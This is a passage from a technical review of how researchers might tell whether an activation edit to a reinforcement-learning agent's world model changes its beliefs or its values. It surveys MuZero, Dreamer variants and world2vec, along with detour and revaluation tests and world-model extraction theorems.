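In practice, MuZero's model doesn't reliably predict values either. He and colleagues, who found that the model becomes less accurate away from familiar behaviour, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They compared the total discounted reward that a chosen sequence of actions earned in the real game with the model's prediction.

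For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest tested, 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. In all three games, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

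To isolate what the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. They then compared searches with and without the policy prior, the action probabilities from the policy network that steer the search. Without the prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search using the game's real dynamics. With the prior, planning in the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. They conclude that the prior keeps the search among actions whose consequences the model predicts fairly well.

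A strong prior can hide an edit to MuZero's rewards, as in the earlier copper coin example, but weakening the prior would send the search into regions where the model is wrong.

Checking the model's beliefs directly is difficult too. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that states rolled forward inside the model usually drift away from the states it computes from real observations, so a researcher cannot assume that an imagined state and a real one mean the same thing. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added image reconstruction to MuZero's training so that its states could be decoded in two board games and three Atari games. Predictions became less accurate over longer simulations, but planning corrected enough of the errors for the agents to play well. Training with image reconstruction makes beliefs easier to inspect, but it also changes what the model learns, so the labels would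 apply to the modified agent and not to ordinary MuZero.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that MuZero-style losses, when applied to samples from a stochastic model, favour models with less variance than the real environment. An unedited model could therefore underestimate how uncertain an outcome is because of its training objective.

### Weak world models behind Pong agents

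Learning from images does not guarantee accurate beliefs either. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn a world model from images and use it to train a policy. They froze each world model, trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, and tested that policy in the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

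| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from one training run, and DreamerV3 was losing at Pong to begin with. But the pattern also appears across a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where the new policy did worse than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

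Lu and colleagues also let an unrelated Pong player act inside the frozen models. The ball vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off the paddle, but the generated games looked consistent when the original policies acted. As with MuZero, the model is most accurate in the states its own policy tends to visit, so a researcher who checks the model's beliefs using only that policy will overestimate their accuracy.

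These results complicate the earlier plan to retrain DreamerV3's actor inside a frozen world model after a reward edit. If the retrained agent behaves strangely, the cause may be the frozen model rather than the edit. To check, the researcher needs to compare it with a second actor, retrained in the same frozen model with the unedited reward. In Pong, the researcher would learn little from this comparison because both actors would probably lose nearly every point. A simple maze is a better first test, provided the actor with the unedited reward can still solve it after retraining.

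One possible explanation is that these world models only need to be accurate near the current policy, because new data keeps correcting them as the policy changes. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models at various stages while the policy kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER was less affected, but Simulus did not get worse and STORM showed no steady trend. The explanation therefore accounts for at most part of the problem.

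The ball is also part of the problem, because it takes up so little of the image that a model can lose it and still reconstruct the picture well. Hafner and colleagues suspected the same cause when DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel. Lu and colleagues added an extra penalty for reconstructing the ball badly. In a separate test where policies learned from the generated images, the penalty raised the average score by 5.8 to 12.0 points for four of the five agents, though all remained far from 21.

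Reward gradients can also give a small but important object more weight, so stopping them to get cleaner labels might make some beliefs less accurate. The ball penalty doesn't use reward gradients, but reward still influences it, because the researchers picked the ball for deciding who scores.

### World models trained without reward

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, keep the task reward out of DreamerV3's world model more thoroughly. A separate exploration actor collects the data. It pursues an intrinsic reward that the agent computes for itself, for example for reaching surprising or rarely visited states. The task reward trains only a reward predictor and a task actor and critic. Their gradients do not reach the world model, and the task reward does not affect where the agent explores.

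Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards. On 25 simulated control tasks, many of the resulting agents performed as well as an agent trained on the task reward throughout. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best reached 51% of the performance of an agent trained that way. These agents had not yet collected any data in pursuit of the task. In later experiments they did, and reward gradients flowed into the world model again, so a researcher who wants clean labels should stop before that stage.

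world2vec goes further and has no reward predictor at all. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, train an encoder and a dynamics model on recordings of random actions. To control the agent, they encode images of the desired outcome as a goal vector z*, and at each decision they search for actions that minimise

Σ_j β_j ‖ẑ_j − z*‖²

where ẑ_j is the state predicted j steps ahead and the weights β_j determine how much each step counts. Replacing z* changes what the agent pursues at its next decision and leaves every prediction alone. That makes it a cleaner value edit than anything available in DreamerV3, but a limited one. A single goal vector cannot express that gold is worth 10 and copper 4.

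The goal also partly depends on the beliefs, because distance depends on how strongly the encoder represents each feature. Suppose it represents position in squares and a door as 0 for shut and 1 for open. Ending up two squares from the goal position then adds 4 to the squared distance, and leaving the door in the wrong state adds 1. If the encoder instead used 0 and 3 for the door, the door would add 9. An agent that had to choose between these two errors would now get the door right, although it represents the same facts.

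Schmidt and colleagues measured how closely the state each model predicted one second ahead matched the state it computed from the real observation, with 100% meaning perfect agreement. The two versions of world2vec scored 96% and 98%, while DreamerV3 scored 52% and TD-MPC2, another agent that learns from reward, scored 16%. The comparison somewhat favours world2vec because the test episodes came from random actions, like its training data, whereas DreamerV3 had learned from its own behaviour. Accurate prediction also did not always lead to good control. The better version of world2vec beat DreamerV3 on two tasks but scored 232 out of 1,000 on CartPole, where DreamerV3 scored 899.

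Leaving out reward isn't enough to make a model accurate. LeWM, which also learns without reward, scored 0% on the same measure. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set a stricter standard that they call faithfulness. Let e(s) be the model's encoding of the true state s, f the real transition and f̂ the learned one. A faithful model satisfies

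f̂(e(s), a) = e(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a

and never gives two different states the same encoding. None of the three models they tested (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) solved its tasks by meeting this standard. They suggest that the policy and value networks of the reward-trained agents may hold predictive information that makes up for the world model's mistakes. If so, mixing happens in both directions, and an edit to the actor could change a belief that the world model lacks.

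World models that don't reconstruct images are also harder to inspect. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which replaces reconstruction with predictions of the model's own internal representation, trains a separate decoder only to show researchers what the model state contains. It stops the decoder's gradients from reaching the world model.

### Reward is also a fact about the world

One could reply that a world model should contain some information about reward. "Touching the gold coin gives a reward of 10" is a fact about the maze, just like the coin's position. An agent could represent this fact accurately without caring about the reward, as someone can know the price of a painting without wanting to own it.

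A world model can contain reward information even if no reward gradients reach it. In Minecraft, for example, DreamerV3 earns a reward the first time it obtains each of 12 items, and its observations include the largest number of each item it has held so far. A model trained only to reconstruct those observations would still need to represent which rewards the agent had already collected. Finding reward information in a world model's state therefore doesn't prove that the state holds values.

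The reply works better for predictions of reward than for predictions of value. The reward for collecting the gold coin does not depend on what the agent does next, but the value of standing near the coin does. If the actor changes and starts walking away from gold, the value of that spot drops even though the maze stays the same. Value gradients therefore bring information about the agent's own habits into the model state, so they threaten the "belief" label more than reward gradients do.

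*CausalDreamer* (2026) divides the internal representation of a Dreamer 4-style world model into four groups, according to whether the agent can control a feature and whether the feature helps predict reward. This division doesn't help much in separating beliefs from values, because the position of the gold coin would belong in a reward-relevant group even though it is a belief. The division is more useful for checking edits, since a change to the reward-irrelevant groups should leave predicted reward unchanged.

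A better test would give one world model several reward functions. Keller and colleagues have such an agent, a simulated walker with a shared world model and separate actors for standing, walking and running. Editing the model state so that it represents the walker as having fallen should affect all three actors, since each needs the walker upright. If an edit affects only the running actor, the edit may have changed either something tied to the reward for running or a belief that matters only for running. To tell which, the researcher would have to put the walker in the corresponding real situation and see whether only the running actor responded, and in the same way.

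### Ranking the designs

The ranking below follows from how each agent learns. No study has yet compared the labels directly by editing all of them.

| Rank | Design | "Belief" label for an edit to the world model | "Value" label for an edit to the reward or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | world2vec | Strong: no reward gradients, and random actions supplied the data | Strong for a change of goal, but one goal cannot express relative worth |
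| 2 | Dreamer with intrinsic exploration and a detached reward predictor | Strong: task reward affected neither the gradients nor the data | Good once the actor retrains or a planner uses the predicted rewards |
| 3 | Dreamer with reward and value gradients stopped | Fair: reward still affected which data the agent collected | As above |
| 4 | Dreamer 4 | Fair: its mask keeps the task out of the predicted video, but reward errors can adjust shared weights | Good for swapping tasks, unless the edited tokens also hold beliefs |
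| 5 | DreamerV2 | Doubtful: reward gradients shaped the model state | Good only after retraining |
| 6 | DreamerV3 | More doubtful: value gradients probably did too | Good only after retraining |
| 7 | MuZero | Weak: the model represents only what helps to predict rewards, values and actions | Weak: one function outputs both reward and next state, and the policy prior can hide the edit |

world2vec comes first because a change of goal acts immediately and no reward shaped its predictions. For the maze with two coins, though, the second design is the better choice, because its reward predictor can give gold and copper different worths. Adding a planner like the one Spieler and Behnke fitted to Dreamer would let a reward edit act without retraining. That combination appears to be untested, and the planner would depend on the model's predictions being accurate, so the researcher should check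 those first with a policy the model has not trained alongside.

The designs that best keep reward out of the world model are the least like an end-to-end policy, in which the task reward shapes every layer. MuZero's labels are the least trustworthy in the table, but its model mixes facts with rewards in a way that is probably closer to what a researcher will find in such a policy.

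## What theory says about telling a belief edit from a value edit

Researchers can check a test on a modular agent only if belief edits and value edits lead to different behaviour in some situation. The two kinds of edit do so when the agent works out each choice from its current beliefs and values, and opening one new route through a maze can reveal the difference. The same test can mislabel the edit if the agent relies on stored results instead.

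### The door and the detour

Take an agent that scores an outcome worth R, reached after k steps, as 0.9^k × R. Target A is worth 4 and lies 2 steps away through a door. Target B is worth 2 and lies 3 steps away along an open path. The agent scores A at 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and B at 0.729 × 2 = 1.46, so it goes to A.

One edit makes the agent represent the door as shut. A's score drops to 0 because the agent finds no way to reach it, so the agent goes to B. Another edit leaves the representation of the door unchanged but lowers A's reward to 1. A's score drops to 0.81, and the agent takes the same path to B.

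Now the researcher opens a second route to A that is 5 steps long and shows it to the agent. The agent with the belief edit scores A at 0.59 × 4 = 2.36, against 1.46 for B, and takes the new route. The agent with the value edit scores A at 0.59 × 1 = 0.59 and still goes to B.

The exact numbers matter little. Any change in worth that makes the agent reject a 2-step route to A will also make it reject a 5-step route. The agent with the belief edit would accept a detour of up to 9 steps before switching to B.

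The detour alone can't identify a value edit, because an edit that pushed the agent's output towards B would also send it to B. In a second test, the researcher closes the detour again and adds a prize worth 3 at A. The agent with the value edit scores A at 0.81 × (1 + 3) = 3.24 and goes there, while the agent that represents the door as shut does not.

| Edit | Original maze | Detour opened | Extra prize at A |
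|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A, through the door | A |
| Door represented as shut | B | A, by the detour | B |
| A worth 1 | B | B | A |
| Output pushed towards B | B | B | B |

A salience edit that cut attention to A's location to a fifth of its original level would match the last row, unless the extra prize were worth more than 5.

Both tests come from animal psychology. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) divide Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rodents into two kinds. Reward revaluation changes what an outcome is worth, and transition revaluation changes what leads to what. In both, the experimenter checks whether the animal changes its earlier choices to match. Adding the prize is a reward revaluation, and opening the detour is a transition revaluation.

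Using them to label edits assumes that the agent recomputes its choice when the maze changes and that the edit does not also affect the detour. If the edit made the agent represent A as unreachable by any route, rather than just one door as shut, the agent would not take the detour, and a belief edit would look like a value edit.

A false belief about the prize itself causes a similar problem. Suppose the edit makes the agent mistake the prize at A for a less valuable kind, worth 1. That is a belief edit, but it gives the same results as the value edit in every column of the table. The researcher could tell them apart by putting a prize of the original kind somewhere else. The agent with the belief edit would treat the new prize as worth 4, while the agent with the value edit would treat it as worth 1.

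### Agents that store their predictions

The assumption that the agent recomputes its choice fails for many agents. Russek and colleagues contrast two extremes. A model-based agent calculates values from single-step transitions and rewards when it chooses, so it can respond correctly to either kind of revaluation as soon as it learns of the change. A model-free agent stores the total reward it expects from each state, and generally has to travel from the starting point to the changed part of the maze before those totals reflect the change.

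The successor representation lies between these extremes. Let R be the list of rewards for every state, and let T be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the agent's current policy. The value of each state is the reward there, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on:

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR

Here I is the identity matrix, and γ is 0.9 in the maze. Each entry of M is the expected number of future visits to one state starting from another, with later visits counting for less. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) describe M in *Predictive representations* as a compiled form of the transition table that discards the individual transitions.

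In the maze, an agent of this kind could store one row of M for each direction it can set out in. The row for the door has an entry of 0.81 for A, and the row for the open path has an entry of 0.729 for B. If the reward at A drops to 1, the agent multiplies the same entries by the new rewards and gets 0.81 for the door and 1.46 for the open path. It then goes to B without relearning anything, so it passes reward revaluation.

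The detour is harder for the agent to adapt to. That corridor was a dead end before the detour opened, so its row has 0 under A. The agent no longer has the single-step transitions it would need to work out a new entry, so it has to relearn the row. If a researcher makes a belief edit by changing the door's entry from 0.81 to 0 and then opens the detour, the agent still goes to B, as it would after a value edit.

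Agents with a successor representation don't have to fail in this way. Russek and colleagues propose two versions that reduce the problem. One updates M at the moment of choice, and the other replays past experience. Without either change, M is inflexible, and *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that people have similar trouble when transitions change.

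Even reward revaluation works only within limits, because M depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that a new reward also changes which policy is best, and that the successor representation cannot supply the new policy by itself. For example, suppose a target C is 2 steps from the start, on a side branch off the path to B. C was worth nothing during training, so the agent always walked past the branch and stored 0 for it. If C becomes worth 10, its correct score is 8.1, but the agent computes 0 × 10 and goes to A. An edit to M is also not purely a belief edit, because M records the agent's habits along with the layout of the maze.

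An agent can pass reward revaluation without even representing which states it will visit. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that keeps a separate value function for each type of reward, such as food and water, and weights them by its current needs. In the maze, it would store 0.81 for the prize at A and 0.729 for the prize at B, then multiply each number by that prize's current worth. Passing reward revaluation therefore doesn't show that an agent has a world model.

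A researcher can guard against these errors by testing the unedited agent first. The researcher shuts the real door, lets the agent learn that it is shut, and opens the detour. If the agent doesn't take the detour, the researcher cannot use the detour test to tell belief edits from value edits in that agent.

### A competent policy determines a world model

The detour test checks one belief at a time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for some agents a researcher could in principle recover every transition probability from the policy alone. Their theorem uses these definitions:

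- **Environment:** a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.
- **Goal:** a request to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose length is its depth, and "or" can join several sequences into one goal.
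- **Agent:** a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and outputs one action without randomness.
- **Competence:** for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, the policy determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose the door in the maze sticks and opens on 80% of pushes. If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 101, the estimate of the door's chance of opening is off by at most 0.06. This bound shrinks as the maximum goal depth grows, so even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on very long goals.

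The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. To find out how often the agent expects the door to open, the researcher offers it two ways to succeed:

- Step left first, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times.
- Step right first, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times.

The agent's first step shows which option it is going for. When k is small, a competent agent steps right, because the door will almost certainly open more than k times. As k rises, the agent eventually switches to stepping left. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is 40 for this door, and the algorithm's estimate is (40 − ½)/50 = 0.79. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error bound includes δ. The researcher needs to see only the agent's first step for each k, not the 50 pushes. Repeatedly halving the range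 of k finds the switch in about six queries.

Richens and colleagues prove that no such method can work for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. An agent that must get through one of two doors on its next step has to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely each is to open. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 60% and 30% or 90% and 10%. An end-to-end policy trained only on tasks like this may have no definite transition probabilities for an edit to change.

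Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned an explicit model from random experience and planned with it, but the extraction used only the agent's policy. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the mean error was 0.171 using goals of depth 10 and 0.155 using goals of depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, the mean errors at the same depths were 0.066 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extraction still worked fairly well.

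Deeper goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models. This is encouraging for detecting belief edits, which requires the extraction to pick up false beliefs as well as true ones.

### Comparing the extracted model before and after an edit

A researcher could run the same queries with and without an activation edit and compare the two sets of probabilities. No published study appears to have done this, and the theorem would first need adjusting because it defines competence by performance in the real environment. An agent that wrongly represents the door as shut performs badly there on goals involving the door. If the edited agent stayed competent by that standard, both estimates of a probability would be within 0.06 of the true value, so they could differ by at most 0.12.

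Richens and colleagues offer a variant that fits better. It requires only that the agent act nearly optimally according to its own world model, and the algorithm then returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. An edited agent is still competent in this sense if it pursues its goals sensibly given what it now represents.

Suppose the estimate for the door drops from 0.79 to 0.01 after an edit, and no other estimate changes. This suggests a belief edit, provided the agent is still pursuing the goal the researcher gave it. But the edit may instead have changed how the agent represents that goal. If it replaced "door" with "window" in the agent's internal version of the goal, the agent would treat every question about the door as one about the window, and the extraction would return the window's probability.

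A change in how much the agent cares about each option also moves the estimate, though by a much smaller factor. An agent that came to care 100 times as much about the "at most k" option would switch at 33 openings instead of 40. The estimate would then be 0.65, although the agent still represented the door as opening 80% of the time.

The other danger is that the edit makes the agent less competent. If the edit made the agent always step left, the estimate would be 0.01, the same as if the agent believed the door was stuck. The researcher can detect this by swapping which first step goes with which answer, so that stepping left now means "more than k". An agent that believes the door is stuck still gives 0.01, but an agent that always steps left now gives 0.99.

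Less tidy damage to an agent is harder to detect. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a policy does badly enough on a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a false world model in which the same policy looks competent. A researcher who extracts a changed model from a damaged agent may therefore have found a model that fits the agent's behaviour but not its beliefs. The researcher could check that the probabilities of all the door's outcomes still add up to 1, and that differently worded goals give the same estimates. An agent that had lost its competence would be unlikely to pass both checks.

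The extraction also misses edits to the agent's belief about its own location. The goals set no time limit for reaching the door, so the best chance of success is the same wherever the agent starts. An edit that makes the agent believe it is in the wrong corner therefore need not change any estimate. A researcher who took unchanged transition probabilities as evidence of a value edit would mislabel this belief edit.

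A more practical obstacle is that the agent must accept goals as input. A maze agent trained only to collect coins has no input for a goal such as "push the door 50 times". Dreamer 4 accepts tasks, but its training did not include arbitrary task sequences joined by "or". Some recent agents follow instructions written in temporal logic, the formal language that Richens and colleagues use for goals, so they would be the natural place to start.

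### Random actions, partial views and single transitions

DreamerV3 samples its actions at random and often sees only part of its environment, so the original theorem would not cover it even if it accepted goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For an agent that acts at random, the researcher looks at which first step is more probable. This makes the estimate less precise. For the 80% door with 50 pushes and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 0.06 to about 0.10. The result also requires δ to be below ½, since an agent could achieve half the best possible success rate on each of these goals by tossing a coin for its first step.

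The same guarantee holds when the agent sees only part of the environment, or even when every state looks identical. Cifuentes explains that an agent with unlimited time will eventually reach the door by wandering at random, so it needs knowledge only for its first step, when it chooses between the two options. The goals refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the transition probabilities at all. Cifuentes also suggests that a penalty for taking too long could make the result false. Dreamer's training discounts later rewards, so the theorem offers limited reassurance about Dreamer.

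Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals combine every possible order of successes and failures, which is an enormous number for 50 pushes. The simpler goals compare only two sequences, such as the door opening r times in a row or failing to open once. A perfect agent facing the 80% door would choose seven openings in a row over one failure, because 0.8⁷ is about 0.21 and the chance of one failure is 0.20, but it would choose one failure over eight openings in a row. Those two choices place the agent's probability that the door opens between about 0.80 and 0.81.

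Lu, Wu and colleagues narrow the demand for competence instead. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal cannot keep to any fixed failure rate below 100% on goals of unlimited depth. They therefore look at one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent is competent at these goals, with δ below ½, then

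|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For the 80% door, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.03. The result holds however badly the agent performs elsewhere in the maze, so a researcher interested in the door and the detour can check only those two.

Lu, Wu and colleagues first filter out transitions where the agent's choices don't fit the true probability, which the builder of a maze would know. After a successful belief edit, the door transition should fail this filter while others still pass. That pattern would be good evidence that the edit was narrow, but it would not prove that the edit changed a belief, because either poor planning or a wrong world model can make a transition fail. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about transitions that fail.

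### Extracting transitions from Q-values

A researcher who can see inside the agent has more than its actions to work with. Many agents compute Q-values. Q(s, a, g) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues to pursue goal g. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover transition probabilities from the equation that accurate Q-values satisfy:

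Q(s, a, g) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)], summed over every next state s′

Here r is the reward for reaching s′ and V is the value of continuing from there. In ordinary Q-learning, the environment supplies the transitions and the agent adjusts its Q-values to fit. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, holds the Q-values, policy and rewards fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities until the two sides agree.

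One goal may not be enough, because two squares equally far from the only reward have the same value, and the Q-values then can't show which of them an action leads to. A second goal closer to one of the squares would give them different values. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment without randomness, one goal is enough for almost every possible reward function. With randomness, having as many goals as states is enough, again for almost every reward function.

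P-learning often works with fewer goals than the theory requires. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four fingertip positions. The Q-values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal at reaching joint angles and speeds that the original agent had never trained on.

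In another experiment, they trained one agent to drive a car to various positions on a hill and another to reach various speeds. The dynamics models that P-learning extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Agents with different goals can apparently hold nearly the same beliefs, and P-learning can reveal this. However, the models' shared errors may come from the extraction method or the network design rather than from the agents' beliefs.

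The main difficulty in labelling edits is that P-learning requires known rewards, because a Q-value, like the critic's estimate, combines the worth of an outcome with the chance of reaching it. Suppose pushing the door leads to A, worth 4, with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. If an edit lowers the Q-value of that push from 3.2 to 1.6 (ignoring discounting), it may have halved either the probability of reaching A or the worth of A.

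Testing the agent on more goals can show whether the edit changed a belief or a value. Suppose a second goal gives a reward of 10 for something else behind the same door, and its Q-value was 8 before the edit. If the Q-value stays at 8, the edit changed the worth of A. If it falls to 4, the edit most likely changed the agent's belief about the door, but halving all the agent's rewards would have the same effect. The researcher therefore needs a third goal that does not involve the door, whose Q-value should stay the same after a belief edit.

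Letcher and colleagues do not cover partially observed environments or agents without Q-values. DreamerV3's critic estimates state values, not action values, and does so for only one reward function, so applying P-learning to DreamerV3 would require changing the agent.

### The limit on what behaviour can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, usually taking the environment as given. Richens and colleagues instead take the goal as given and infer the environment. In both cases, researchers need to know two of the environment, goal and policy to infer the third.

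Even in a known environment, an agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine its reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change what the agent does. An experimenter who can rearrange the maze can rule out many of the alternative reward functions. The detour test uses the same idea, but inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent acts optimally in each new maze, and a belief edit may make that assumption false.

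Inferring beliefs and goals together is even harder. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies how to infer both from a policy alone, and finds no inverse reinforcement learning method that attempts this. It treats the problem as purely mathematical because the computation would probably be infeasible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a suitable planner can reconcile any policy with any reward function, and that a reasonable preference for simplicity does not single out the true combination of planner and reward function. Acting on some of the remaining combinations would lead to very bad decisions. Classical decision theory derives unique beliefs and values from an agent's choices, but only if the agent satisfies strict rationality axioms. Richens and colleagues object that this approach might assign beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random.

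Researchers who edit activations can compare the agent with its unedited self, which someone who only watches an agent can't do. If they can assume that the edit changed only the agent's beliefs, its values, or the way it turns them into actions, they can often use the tests above to work out which. A modular agent's design can support that assumption, as Dreamer 4's one-way mask partly does. An end-to-end policy has no comparable barrier, and an edit that slightly changed all three could produce the results in any row of the door-and-detour table.

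## Behavioural tests on agents whose design is known

Researchers have run tests like the detour and the added prize on artificial agents whose design they fully knew. Several agents that had a model of reward kept heading for a target after it had lost most of its worth. Failing a reward test is therefore weak evidence about how an agent is built or what an edit did to it.

### One pattern, two explanations

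*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes a revaluation experiment on people that Ida Momennejad and colleagues published in 2017. Participants learned two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence followed by a different reward, for example 1→3→5, worth 10, and 2→4→6, worth 1.

The experimenters then changed the task and showed participants only the later part of each sequence, starting from stimulus 3 or 4. In the reward condition, they swapped the two rewards. In the transition condition, they swapped the final stimuli, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5, but each final stimulus kept its reward. Either change made 2 the better place to start. Participants then chose between 1 and 2, which they had not seen since the change.

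People performed well above chance in both conditions but far from perfectly, and they did slightly better in the reward condition. A purely model-free learner would fail in both conditions, while a purely model-based learner would succeed in both. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine model-based planning with a successor representation, the stored table of expected future visits, which can adjust to new rewards but not to new transitions.

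Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the human pattern with a different mechanism. Their network stores individual experiences and retrieves those that best match the current stimulus and context. The participants' scores fit both explanations, so they can't show which is right.

### Which algorithms pass which tests

In a simulation, the mechanism is known from the start. Russek and colleagues put several learning algorithms through three tasks in a maze made of squares:

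- **Latent learning:** The agent explores an empty maze at random. The experimenters then place it repeatedly on one square, where it finds a reward.
- **Detour:** The agent learns the shortest path to a reward. The experimenters block that path and place the agent next to the barrier until it learns that the way is shut.
- **Policy revaluation:** The agent learns to walk to a reward from two starting points. The experimenters then put a larger reward elsewhere and start the agent there, so it learns about the reward without learning to walk to it.

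An algorithm passes if its values favour the best path as soon as it is back at the start, with no further experience of the maze.

| Algorithm | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free values with one step of lookahead | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Stored successor representation | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Successor representation recomputed at each choice | Pass | Pass | Fail |
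| Successor representation updated by replay, enough replay | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Successor representation updated by replay, too little replay | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Dyna-Q (stored action values updated by replay), enough replay | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dyna-Q, too little replay | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Full model-based planning | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that made the failing algorithms pass, but poor settings can make an otherwise successful algorithm fail. A pass therefore rules out several designs, while a failure may only mean that the agent was badly tuned.

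The third row is the most awkward for labelling edits. That agent has learned the correct transitions and knows about the larger reward. It still walks to the smaller one because its predictions follow its old habits, as with target C on the side branch. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't value the larger reward or doesn't know the way there.

The replay rows show that the same agent can pass or fail depending on how much time it has before the test. In the policy revaluation task, Russek and colleagues let the successor-representation agent replay 10,000 recorded steps. Testing an edited agent immediately might therefore produce a different label from testing it after it has replayed its experience.

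An agent's experience before the test also affects its behaviour. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) trained neural-network versions of the successor representation in a grid and a maze. Some agents had 50 unrewarded trials, followed by 50 with a reward at the goal. Agents whose early trials ended at the future goal learned the reward faster than agents that had wandered freely, had practised reaching the wrong place, or had not explored at all. If a researcher compares two edited agents with the same architecture but different histories, a difference in their scores may come from those histories rather than the edits.

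### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this kind of experiment into a test for artificial agents, called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified it. The environment has two places, T1 and T2, that end the episode and give a reward. Every other reward is zero. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave.

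| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

The agent is not told that the reward has changed. During phase 2 it can discover that T1 is now worth 1, but it cannot revisit the rest of the environment. At regular intervals, the researchers pause learning and measure the agent's average return, usually from starting points across the whole environment.

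The change is small, but it reverses the best direction almost everywhere. The original grid version is 25 by 4 squares and uses a discount factor of 0.97. In phase 1, T1 is the better target unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2, whereas in phase 2 T1 is better only if it is at least 23 steps nearer.

An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in both phase 1 and phase 2. If it does so only in phase 1, Wan and colleagues call it non-adaptive, and if it fails phase 1, they make no judgement. Phase 3 is a check on failures. An agent that still does badly there may be unable to learn the new task, or may have stopped learning because its learning rate fell too low.

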